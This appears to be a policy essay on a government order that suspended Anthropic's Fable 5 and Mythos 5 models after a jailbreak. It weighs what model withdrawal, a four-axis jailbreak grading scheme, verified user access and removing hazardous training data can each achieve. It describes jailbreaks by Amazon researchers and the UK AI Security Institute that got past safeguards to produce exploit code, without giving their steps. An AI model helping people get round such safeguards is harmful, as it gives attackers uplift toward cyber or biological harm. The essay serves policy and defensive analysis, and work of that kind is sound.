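Anthropic complained that the government's order gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

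Anthropic later found eight models that could write the same exploit code, including its own small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. If the tests were fair, this is strong evidence that the jailbreak gave little uplift. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its model back on sale, and the government has not published its own evidence.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. When that classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did think this of the old safeguards, the order is harder to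 justify.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, describes the return as a bargain in which Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic presents its promises as an extension of nearly two years of joint testing. They include giving officials early access to new models and their safeguards, and telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

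### What withdrawal can achieve

Suppose the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, and a criminal had used it on the day of release to find an unknown flaw in banking software. Shutting off the model three days later would have stopped other people from using it to find more flaws, including anyone with a variant of the jailbreak that a patch would have missed. But the criminal would still have known about the first flaw, and only repairing the software would have made that knowledge useless.

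The June order may also have done some harm to repair efforts. The organisations using Mythos 5 were defenders, and they lost access for at least two weeks, when they would have needed the model most if the leaked information had been dangerous. For cyberattacks, a better order would have cut off the public but let defenders keep access on condition that they worked on the affected software.

Nationality is also a poor basis for deciding whom to stop. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American who wanted to attack a power grid would have kept his access, while a foreign engineer protecting the same grid would have lost hers.

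Once someone has used a jailbreak to extract hazardous biological or chemical information, withdrawing the model mainly helps against people who still need more answers. It could also give investigators time to search the logs without new users exploiting the jailbreak.

### Grading a jailbreak on four axes

CNAS proposed its grading system during the suspension because the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. The system's four criteria are universality (how broadly the jailbreak works), depth (whether it lasts beyond one exchange), unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the method).

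The two Fable 5 jailbreaks show how much information such a grade would require. The last column adds an invented case in which one person gets a single answer that is enough to cause a catastrophe.

| | Amazon researchers | UK AI Security Institute | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Narrow, by Anthropic's account | Unclear | One request |
| Depth | Unclear | Long autonomous tasks | One exchange |
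| Unlocks | Low, by Anthropic's account | Unclear | Extreme |
| Diffusion | A few companies' researchers | One expert team | One person |

CNAS would match the response to the risk. The mildest response would be a patch, followed by broader changes to safeguards and identity checks, and the strongest would be cutting off public access. On the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak called for a patch, but the government went straight to the strongest measure. The institute's jailbreak might pose a higher risk because it worked on long tasks, but nobody could rate that risk without knowing what the jailbreak unlocked.

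The invented case has the lowest possible grade on three of the four axes. If officials averaged the grades, they would treat it as minor, even though a patch comes too late. CNAS does not specify how to combine the axes. A sensible rule would be to treat an incident as severe if its grade for unlocks is extreme, whatever the other three grades are.

Diffusion measures how far the jailbreak method has spread, but after a patch, the spread of the answers matters more. Officials could therefore add to the assessment how many accounts received a seriously dangerous answer and how long that answer will stay harmful.

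### Verified access

The measures that deal best with irreversible extraction act before it happens, and one of them is deciding who may ask. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to help a virus escape immunity. No classifier can tell which of them is asking based on the question alone, and users can easily lie about their purpose.

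Wybitul proposes that developers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set access rules for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. A user who wanted gene-editing protocols would have to prove their identity, which costs under $2 with existing services, and a user who asked about viral surface proteins would need a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse both kinds of request by default, so an unverified person could no longer assemble a dangerous plan from questions that each look innocent.

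The inconvenience might be small. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's data on Claude usage that even requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the burden would fall mostly on biologists, some of whom work in countries where the required certificates don't exist. The company would also hold a record linking named people to sensitive questions.

Verified access can increase the risk if the developer relaxes other safeguards for verified users. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Suppose five of the 50 determined actors in the earlier example get an exemption, and this raises each one's chance of getting everything he needs from 0.6% to 50%. Those five alone would cause 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 attacks a year, about eight times the original figure for all 50. Exemptions are safe only if very few determined actors can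 get one. Keeping the classifiers on for verified users would avoid this problem but would also block more of their legitimate work.

The proposal also depends on recognising which category an answer belongs to. If a separate classifier does this, a jailbreak that fools the classifier also bypasses the identity check. Wybitul considers giving different users different models, so that the public one lacks the hazardous knowledge, but thinks maintaining dozens of versions would be impractical. Another suggestion is to confine each kind of knowledge to its own part of the model, so that an attacker who avoided activating that part would also lose access to the knowledge stored there. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Wybitul presents the whole scheme as a concept to be tested.

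With even a simple identity check, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running in June for the people the order allowed.

### Removing hazardous training data

A jailbreak can't extract information that a model doesn't contain. A developer can leave hazardous documents out of the training data, as Redwood Research proposed for most biology in general-purpose models, or try to remove the information from a finished model through further training. The second method, called unlearning, is less dependable. Wybitul cites research in which many forms of unlearning hid the knowledge without removing it, and notes that developers find it hard to define a dangerous capability or to remove it without damaging other capabilities.

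Leaving the documents out of the training data is more thorough, but the developer has to decide what to omit before an expensive training run and can't easily extend the list afterwards. A capable model might also work out some of the missing material from general biology and chemistry, or read it in a document the user supplies. For software flaws the method is close to useless, because a model has to be able to find flaws to help repair them.

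Where it does work, it lowers the uplift for everyone, including people monitoring would miss. If it cut the uplift in the example from 2 percentage points to half a point, the expected number of attacks would fall from 0.006 to 0.0015 a year without improving the safeguards. Redwood's separate biology model for verified customers would let a company keep most of the benefit.

The developer can also test the result more directly than it can test a classifier, by switching off every safeguard and having experts measure how much the model still helps with the harmful task. The experts may fail to bring out everything the model knows, but they don't have to predict future jailbreaks.
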